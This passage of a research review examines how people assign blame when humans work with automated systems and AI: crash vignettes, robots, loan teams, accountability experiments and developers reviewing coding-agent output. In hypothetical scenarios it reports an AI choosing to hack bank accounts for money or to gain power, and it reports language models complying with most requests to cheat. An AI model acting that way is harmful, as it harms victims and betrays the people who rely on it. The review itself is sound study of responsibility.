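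Peng Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in cars that a person supervises. In *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021), participants judged a crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it than when the human driver did. They also thought the victim should receive more compensation, and they assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer, so some of that blame fell on people. These results are evidence against the claim that a tool's error should not count against it. Liu and colleagues suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, which then increase blame.

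*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, in which a person and a machine each acted on their own initiative in driving, medicine or military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they blamed a machine that did so as much as a person who did. The result therefore supports none of the three meanings of "just a tool".

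| Experiment | Who had control | Who made the mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine | A driver and a supervisor | One of them | Whichever made it |
| Awad and Levine | A driver and a supervisor | Both | The person |
| Meier and colleagues | A person and a machine, each acting independently | One or both | Whichever broke a norm |
| Franklin and colleagues | A person or a machine alone | The only driver | The machine |
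| Liu and colleagues | A machine and a supervising person | One of them | The machine and its maker |

Shared control explains part of the disagreement. When a person and a machine both fail, people can blame the person, who could have chosen to act. When the machine is alone in the car, there is no such person to blame. But the division of control cannot explain why, when only one party erred, Liu and colleagues found extra blame for automation and Awad and Levine did not.

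A machine that acts alone does not always get more blame. In a study by Renier and colleagues, participants blamed an algorithm less than a person for wrongly rejecting an application. Blame may depend on the task because a fatal crash provokes more anger than a rejected mortgage, or because a moving car seems more like an agent than a program that sorts forms. Testing either explanation would require an experiment that included both driving and processing applications.

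### How independently the machine acts

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, psychologists at North Carolina State University, tested whether a robot's autonomy affects how much people blame it. NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* reports that 164 people read about failures at work and divided the blame among a human, a robot and environmental factors. They blamed a non-autonomous robot only slightly more than the environment, but blamed an autonomous one almost as much as the human.

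The result for the non-autonomous robot fits the claim that the user of a tool is at fault, and the result for the autonomous robot partly fits the excuse that the machine did it. But the human's job also changed, from operating the robot to monitoring it. Someone who only monitored the robot had done less to cause the accident, so participants may have been responding to the human's role as well as the robot's autonomy.

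Kneer and Stuart avoided this problem in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* by keeping the human side of the story the same. In their story, a farming company relied on a robot called Jarvis to manage its potato fields. Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The simplest version of Jarvis had no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced version had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

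The 347 participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. They were also much less willing to agree that it had known about the risk to people's health, yet they thought its action was about as wrong as the others'. The simplest Jarvis was aware of a risk of pollution but had no concept of pollution. Participants may have resolved this contradiction by deciding that it did not really know.

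Participants also judged the company more reckless, and more wrong to have used Jarvis, when the robot was simplest. The difference in how much they blamed the company just missed statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from the user to a more sophisticated machine, as they would have to for the excuse to work. But participants may have judged the company more harshly because it is more careless to put a robot in charge of fertiliser when it knows nothing about pollution, and not because they shifted blame between the company and the robot.

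Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided for itself in a case closer to the work of a coding agent. A user's instruction led the AI to hack into bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI set itself the goal of gaining power and then decided that it needed money. Participants gave the user and the AI separate ratings from 0 to 100.

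When the user ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI chose the method, average blame was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. People therefore seem to care whether the AI chose the harmful act, but not much about any further independence it had.

A user who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a theft, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The fall from 87 to 50 is therefore not good evidence that people excuse someone because a machine did the damage. A proper test would have the same user make the same innocent request of a human assistant, who then decides to rob a bank.

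Carro and Lagnado did not run that comparison, but they swapped the two roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table gives the average blame for whoever filled each role.

| Role | Filled by an AI | Filled by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Hacks on those orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asks only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 74 | 94 |

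Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role, by 20 to 40 points. Franklin and colleagues found the opposite for sole drivers. One possible reason is that hacking a bank is deliberate, while a crash is usually a mistake. People may readily assume that a human thief meant harm but be less sure what an AI meant, whereas nobody's intentions are in question in an accident.

The way people describe a machine can also make it seem more like a person. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo had two groups of participants read about the same wrongdoing by an AI, but for one group the AI had a personal profile describing it as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog. The profile raised average ratings of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, and Joo concludes from this and two other studies that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it receives. The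 profile didn't describe what the AI could do or how much it decided. A company that gives its coding agent a name and a cheerful manner might therefore direct some blame towards the agent without changing how it works.

### Who else there is to blame

How much people blame one party also depends on who else is involved. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that when participants blamed the person more, they blamed the machine less, and vice versa.

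Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as strongly a cause as the AI. Their ratings of the AI barely changed, but their ratings of the user fell, even though this version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Adding the developer seems to have shifted blame away from the user but not from the AI.

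Splitting the machine into parts had a similar effect on blame for the user. When the story described a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though nothing about the user had changed. Describing more technical parts may make the user seem further from the harm, which should worry anyone who relies on an incident report to decide who was at fault.

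In that experiment, participants could give everyone a high rating. Other researchers make participants divide a fixed total, which can produce different results from the same opinion. Suppose a reader of the customer-record case thinks the developer and the agent each deserve 80 out of 100. If the reader has to divide 100 points between them, each gets 50. If the researchers add the mail-order company, and the reader thinks it deserves 40 out of 100, the developer's share drops to 40, even though the reader's opinion of the developer hasn't changed.

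In Joo's first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among an AI, its programmers, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind that people perceived in the AI was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. Because the shares had to total 100%, any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share, even though the pattern resembles the scapegoating that Helen Nissenbaum worried about. The study is still informative about whose share fell, because the company's did and the programmers' and the government's did not fall significantly. Joo's later studies used separate scales.

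### Changing the name but not the case

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, came closest to testing the effect of a name. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, each in two versions that differed only in whether the thing that injured someone was called an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one account, a worker was repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a sharp metal rod that the robot or machine was moving along the line went through the worker's shoulder.

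Participants blamed the "autonomous robot" more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.35 in the second. They also thought it had more agency, meaning the ability to plan, choose and control itself, and in the statistical analysis this appeared to explain much of the extra blame. They did not think it had more feelings. Each participant read four accounts with each label, which may have drawn attention to the difference between the labels.

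The label had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the manager responsible for safety, and the two averages differed by only 0.03 points. That counts against both claims about the user, since if either were true, we would expect participants to blame the manager more in the "machine" version.

In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot that had shot a civilian. They blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, with an average of 3.5 compared with 3.0. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole did not agree that the robot was to blame. They blamed the commanding officer and the operator much more, at around 5 in both versions.

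These studies changed two words at once, "autonomous" and "robot", and neither version used the word "tool". They suggest that a name can slightly change how much people blame a device. The manager in these stories had a formal duty to keep people safe, which probably limited how much a label could matter. A developer's duty to find an obscure fault in an agent's code is less clear, so a label might matter more there.

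Believing that something is a tool does not determine whether people hold it responsible either. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as a car with right of way approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or did not. Participants rated their agreement that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

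After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower and the assistant's 47 points higher when the assistant had been active than when it had been inactive. After an averted crash, the same comparison showed the driver's rating 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool throughout.

Even with the 47-point increase, participants were on average neutral at best about whether the active assistant was responsible for the crash. The inactive assistant's average rating was 143 points below the driver's. Because the scale ends at 100, the inactive assistant's average was at most −43, which is a firm denial of responsibility, and adding 47 brings it to at most 4. By the same reasoning, the active assistant averaged at least 37 after an averted crash, so participants credited it for a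 success more clearly than they blamed it for a crash.

A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI assistant with a warning system that did not use AI. Whether that system was active made no significant difference to its rating or the driver's. But Longin and colleagues tested it only in scenarios that ended in a crash, and the AI assistant's rating had risen far more when a crash was averted. People might also credit an ordinary warning system with preventing an accident, as they credit a smoke alarm that wakes a family in time.

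The follow-up partly supports the claim that a tool's user is at fault, since the ordinary system did not significantly reduce the driver's responsibility rating. The main study partly supports the excuse, because an active AI assistant did lower that rating, although the driver still scored 68 points above the assistant after a crash. Participants called both systems tools, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps what people assume AI can do.

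### Working with an AI or with a colleague

More recent experiments seem to contradict the finding that people hold a person less responsible when that person uses an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a mistake made by a two-member team in a bank's loan department, but weren't told which member was at fault. One member was always a human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being the human.

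| Person judged and team's error | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Share left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 52.2 |
| An employee, falsified client data | 64.6 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| An employee, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 35.0 |
| Oneself, unaffordable loans | 58.9 | 48.5 | 41.2 |
| Another person, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 35.9 |
| Oneself, discrimination (repeat) | 55.6 | 45.3 | 44.4 |

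Nyilasy and colleagues report that people gave the human 7 to 14 points more blame when the partner was an AI. The largest gap was probably 13 points, not 14, because they give the average for falsified data as 65.59 in one place and 64.59 in another, and only the lower figure fits the overall effect in that study.

The result supports the claim that the person using a tool is at fault, and people applied that claim even to themselves. But they still gave the AI between a third and a half of the responsibility. In the first study they gave it slightly more than half, and they took more responsibility only compared with people who shared it with a human colleague.

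Answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI. Most people who judged two humans split the blame almost evenly, which is the obvious answer when the story gives no reason to blame either. With an AI partner, a majority may have moved the slider towards the human and a minority towards the AI, which would produce the higher average.

In the second study, participants thought the human had more autonomy than the AI, and this accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. In the fourth study, participants attributed less mind to the AI than to a human, but this did not explain the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as bound by the role an organisation gives it, however clever it is. That is plausible, but they measured perceived autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, and some participants may have adjusted their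 view of the AI to fit the answer they had just given. The researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers cannot check the analyses against a plan made in advance.

Nyilasy and colleagues' results don't conflict with those of Longin and colleagues, because the comparisons were different. Longin and colleagues compared a driver with an active AI assistant to one whose assistant was inactive and who therefore drove without help. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person with an AI partner to a person with a human partner.

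Whether AI reduces or increases human responsibility depends on the comparison. Suppose people would give 90 points of responsibility to a developer who wrote the faulty merge alone, 65 to one who approved an agent's code and 50 to one who approved a colleague's. Using an agent then lowers the developer's responsibility by 25 points compared with working alone, but raises it by 15 compared with approving a colleague's code. These numbers are invented, and neither study measured all three situations, but they show how both studies' results can be true.

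The comparison matters because companies adopt coding agents for different reasons. Colleagues may be a little more forgiving of a bad change when an agent wrote it if the developer used to work alone, but they may be less forgiving if the developer used to review a junior programmer's work.

### What invented cases leave out

All these experiments asked people to judge hypothetical events. Awad and Levine and their colleagues defend this method by arguing that the large differences research has found between hypothetical and real moral situations mostly concern what people themselves would do. Judgements about other people's actions may carry over better. If so, the most surprising results of the loan experiments are also the least reliable, because participants were judging themselves with nothing at stake. The third-person versions would be more reliable, and they showed gaps of a similar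 size.

People may also have understood "responsible" in different ways. Someone who moves a slider towards "I am responsible" may be admitting fault, or may only mean that checking the loans was part of the job. The customer-record developer could likewise accept that checking was part of the job and still deny being at fault.

It is even less clear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad, Levine and their colleagues point out that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without thinking it deserves punishment. Participants may also have blamed the car as a stand-in for its manufacturer, since they gave the two similar ratings. If so, some of the blame that seems to excuse the user is aimed at the manufacturer, and a participant who gives a coding agent 40 points may want its developer to pay for the damage.

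Researchers who write vignettes also decide which facts are certain. In the crash stories, participants knew who had swerved and who had failed to. In the meeting about the customer records, people would first have to agree on whether a two-second look was a mistake, since the tests had passed and the agent had been reliable. In the loan stories, participants learned nothing about what either team member had done. A real bank would have records of what the AI recommended and whether the employee changed it, and those could easily matter more than whether the partner was a human or a machine.

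Public reactions also depend on details that researchers leave out to keep the comparison fair. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for this, but the rumour gave people a vivid reason to blame the driver. The story of the woman who rang the mail-order company about her former husband's parcels could have the opposite effect, because it makes the harm easy to picture and includes no careless developer.

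## Does being held responsible make people check more carefully?

If people check a machine carelessly because they expect it to be blamed for errors, holding them responsible for the result should make them check more carefully. Experiments only partly support this. In a flight simulation, students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. Similar accountability made no significant difference for professional pilots or for people choosing between job applicants.

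### What people are accountable for

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the student experiment in 2000 as *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or how well they tracked a moving target. A comparison group was not accountable for anything. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that accountability for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that both omission and commission errors fell. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

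The difference makes sense because checking the aid against the gauges takes time and attention, and students who had to justify their tracking scores had a reason to watch the target instead. Similarly, a company that holds developers accountable for how many changes they deliver each week gives them a reason to check less.

In the 1998 experiment with the false engine fire, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Two 1996 papers had already reported this pattern among students and pilots: *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues).

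The researchers chose which pilots to make accountable but could not control who felt accountable, so the link between that feeling and checking is only a correlation. Careful people may be more likely to do both. Suppose that feeling accountable has no effect on checking and that half the pilots are careful by habit. Careful pilots check 80% of the time and the others 30%, and the same percentages of each group say they feel accountable. Pilots who feel accountable will then check 66% of the time and the rest 41%. Pilots who had just double-checked an alarm may also have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable.

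Accountability may still help pilots, even though they didn't check more carefully when experimenters assigned it. Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's request may add very little. Students with nothing at stake have more room to change.

### Later experiments

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. The aid was 60% reliable for some students and 80% reliable for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when the researchers made students accountable. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability reduces the harm from unreliable automation. It may have made students check more or ignore a poor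 aid. With only about 13 students in each of the four groups, the result needs repeating.

Kupfer and colleagues measured checking directly. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated another, and participants could discover these errors only by opening pages behind the main screen.

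One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems made errors, so checking the ratings was essential. The researchers told a third group that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

The third group felt more responsible, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6 in the basic group, but they did not check significantly more. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the basic group and 15.2 in the group that had read about errors. This makes it less likely that the pilots who felt accountable checked more because of that feeling. It doesn't rule that out, since a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 30, and the instructions did not say who would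 read the explanations.

The warning about errors had a limited effect too. Most measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second task, people who had read the warning spent longer on records of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but those pages did not contain the planted errors. Even so, a warning about errors gives people more reason to think a check will find something than a reminder that they will be held responsible for what they miss.

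Wilkins points out that earlier studies kept an experimenter in the room as an authority figure, which most employers cannot do. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview about their decisions, while the others believed that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes an experiment of the same design, reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more with their partner and took more time. This suggests that accountability can affect people's behavior even without an authority figure in the room. However, the other group may have been careless because they believed nobody was recording anything, and sharing resources with a machine is different from checking its work.

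### Do people escape punishment by delegating to a machine?

Being able to blame the machine can make people less vigilant only if they expect the excuse to work. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether it works in a laboratory experiment with real money. Each of 149 people spent up to five minutes on ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant for some people and an algorithm for others. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

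The computer picked one answer at random, and the other participant earned a bonus if it was correct. Everyone also decided in advance, for each possible choice and outcome, how much to add to or deduct from the pay of the person whose choice affected them. They could add or deduct up to 40 points, each worth 10 euro cents. The table shows the average adjustment in points.

| Possible delegate and outcome | Used own work | Delegated |
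|---|---|---|
| Person, success | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Machine, success | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Person, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.43 points more than people who had done the work themselves, a statistically significant difference worth about 44 cents. People who had delegated to another person received only 0.97 points more, which was not significant. Even after failures, the average adjustment was a reward, so "escaping punishment" here means getting a larger bonus.

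Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Their tests don't establish this, because they compared delegating with doing the work oneself separately for each type of delegate, instead of comparing the two gains, 4.43 and 0.97, with each other. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the type of delegate made no difference. People who delegated to a machine also gained 3.22 points after a success, so participants may have been slightly more generous to them whatever the outcome.

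Participants also did not seem to seek protection from blame. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, not a significant difference. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made many mistakes on the puzzles, which is a good reason to do so. Feier and colleagues warn that people might exploit the leniency once they know about it.

People behave less honestly when they can leave the dishonest part to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, several of which used a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and earned a cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

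When a machine reported for participants, their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest if they had to specify what the machine should report for each number. That fell to about 50% if they trained it by choosing examples, and to about 15% if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer instructions let people get a machine to cheat without telling it to. The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, because anyone who set the dial one notch away from full accuracy counted as dishonest.

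The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine or a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not do so significantly more often with a language model than with a person. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but significant difference. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, whereas the language models, all now superseded, carried out about 60% to 95%.

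Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behavior with delegation in a game where players risk losing their money unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. Cheating also differs from careless checking because a cheat wants the bad result, but the two can overlap at work. A developer who tells a coding agent only to "make the tests pass" can later deny asking for a shortcut, and has a reason not to look for one.

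### Blame without control

People can also be held accountable for failures they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace the water because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

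The operators couldn't read the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the headlines left out the managers, who had known about the blocked pipe for weeks, and the designers of the control room. The operators were acting on instrument readings that misled them, so a crew more afraid of blame might well have done the same.

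To find out how much an operator really contributes, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, used a measure from information theory. Let Y be what the system indicates and X what the person does. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the system indicated. The person's share is

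H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the system's indication completely determines what the person does, and 1 if the indication has no effect on what they do. If a light is red half the time and green half the time, and the operator follows it 90% of the time in each case, the share is 0.47. The share measures how independently people act, which may have little to do with how well they act. For example, an operator who ignored the light and tossed a coin would have a share of 1.

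Douer and colleagues applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, or once in about 3,900 alerts, a sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk.

Flushing a container with milk in it costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Inspecting an empty one delays production and costs 750. The operators estimated that they could judge correctly whether a container was empty 90% of the time. Even when their judgment contradicts an alert, the container is empty 99.8% of the time. Obeying the alert then costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while inspecting the container costs about 748 in lost time. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator's calculated share is zero.

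The researchers also asked five people at the factory about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager thought the person was fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. In another scenario, the operator suspected a false alert, checked, and found the alert was right. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay caused by checking. An operator at this factory could expect blame both for trusting the system and for checking it.

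Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. The managers reasonably argued that the operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. A full container usually lasts four hours, so anyone who knew about the refill would have doubted the alert. But calling about every alert would mean about 3,900 calls a month to catch one error. It would be better to show operators on the screen when each container was last filled.

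Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied the same question with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair used an alert system to help sort items into intact and defective, while the other watched. Of the two systems tested, one was right 87% of the time and the other 69%, about as often as the students would have been without help. Both students then rated the user's contribution on a seven-point scale.

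| | More accurate system | Less accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| User's ideal share | 12% | 69% |
| User's measured share | 49% | 81% |
| User's own rating | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observer's rating | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer warn that observers such as managers may attribute too much responsibility to users when a system is far more capable than the user, though their evidence for this is mixed. Compared with users, observers distinguished less between the two systems and rated the user's contribution somewhat higher with the accurate one. But the researchers concluded that the results for the accurate system did not support their prediction that observers would overrate the user's responsibility. Both groups recognised that the system did most of the work.

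The observers may have been right, because users contributed far more than they should have. The published response rates imply that users sorted about 81% of items correctly with the accurate system, when always following it would have given 87%. Pressing them to take more responsibility could have made the results worse.

### When accountability can help

Accountability gives people more reason to check, because they bear more of the loss from any error they miss. In the earlier example of a coding agent with a 2% error rate, the developer bore only a tenth of the loss, so a review was worth just over a minute of the developer's time. If the developer had to answer for the whole loss, a review would be worth 12 minutes.

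Holding developers responsible works only if they can find the errors. If too little time or information reduces the chance of finding one from 50% to 5%, the value of a review falls back to just over a minute, even for a developer who is responsible for the whole loss. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a more extreme case, in which operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, with confusing displays and too little training. Threatening to punish them would not have given them more time or clearer displays.

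People who find a problem must also be able to act on it. The cheese factory's operators were free to leave the control room and inspect a container, but they would have a reason not to if colleagues blamed them for the delay. Similarly, a developer who can formally reject an agent's change has a reason not to if they must explain every late release.

Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helped most when people knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decision and did not know their audience. Someone who learns this only afterwards has more reason to defend the decision than to reconsider it. Nobody yet knows how long the effects last, because most experiments have been short.

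Blaming the developer four days after the customer-record merge could not have improved that review. It might improve the next one if the developer has time to read the code, can find out which customers share an e-mail address, and can refuse the change without being punished for the delay.

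## How well do developers supervise AI coding assistants?

Developers often miss errors in AI-written code when no test fails, and they are usually confident about the code they got wrong. They also approve nearly all the actions coding agents ask to take, including some dangerous ones. It is less clear how much harm this does, because developers can undo many mistakes and may never notice others.

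### An experiment with hidden errors

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent. All knew basic Python, but only seven rated themselves as advanced. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third.

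Participants could hand in a program only after it had passed automatic checks. The correct code and the silently defective code passed, but the visibly failing code did not, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the full list of requirements. They had enough information to find every defect, so accepting defective code was a commission error.

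One of the tasks resembled the customer-record merge. The agent had to list who had attended each class and remove duplicate check-ins. Its code kept a single list of members already recorded, instead of one for each class, so anyone who attended two classes was left off the second attendance list. Three of the 12 people given code with this defect fixed it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied from one in 12, when the agent merged back-to-back bookings, to nine in 12, when it ignored refunds, so the overall figure could have been much higher or lower with a different set of defects. The visible failures have no comparable rate, because nobody could hand in a program until the checks passed.

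After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 (79%) of the 43 programs in which they had left a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed, so the ratings were of very little use for identifying faulty programs.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than people who rated themselves lower.

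Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't mean that another five minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects.

Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, although a small benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. People who use agents often may learn how to get work out of them without learning how to find the agents' mistakes.

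### Checks that could not find the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and logs to trace how far each person got with each silent defect. Few of the misses came from not checking at all.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
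| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, such as reading and editing the code directly.

The biggest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they were given or asking the agent to "check" its work. Neither was likely to reveal the refund defect, in which the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To expose it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero.

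In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. A log of their activity would still show that they had run a relevant test. Similarly, some students in Manzey's life-support simulation opened the decisive readings without taking them in.

Participants' overall activity was a poor guide to how well they checked the code. They typed and moved the cursor at about the same rate on silently defective code as on correct code. When they fixed a silent defect, they were not typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading and thinking during those pauses, although some may have been waiting for the agent to make a repair.

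### How long a visible failure helps

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They also report that participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the fixes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

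The effect wearing off also doesn't fully explain the numbers. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the failure's effect had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Tiredness or chance may have contributed, since the group with the low rate always met the silent defect last in the round. In Manzey's simulation, by contrast, a single early failure kept students more careful for the rest of the session.

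Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, which they did on more than 90% of these tasks in both rounds, but more of their checks addressed a relevant risk.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the laboratory. After failing a task, one participant suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions", and a third of the agent's programs did contain a silent defect. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to look so hard for defects.

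### Is it worse with an AI than with a colleague?

Dissanayake and colleagues did not test how well people find the same defects in a colleague's code or in their own. People may therefore have missed some of the defects because any code is hard to review.

A smaller experiment did compare an AI with human partners. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025), Welter, Schneider and colleagues studied pair programming, in which two developers work together at one computer. The 19 participants were students with programming experience, according to Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025). Six pairs worked together, and seven students worked alone with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types.

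The researchers divided what participants said into episodes in which someone needed or shared knowledge, then classified how each ended. They distinguished "assimilation", when a person understood the contribution, from "trust", when a person accepted it without fully understanding it, as in "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Trust in this sense is closer to reliance than to an attitude of trust.

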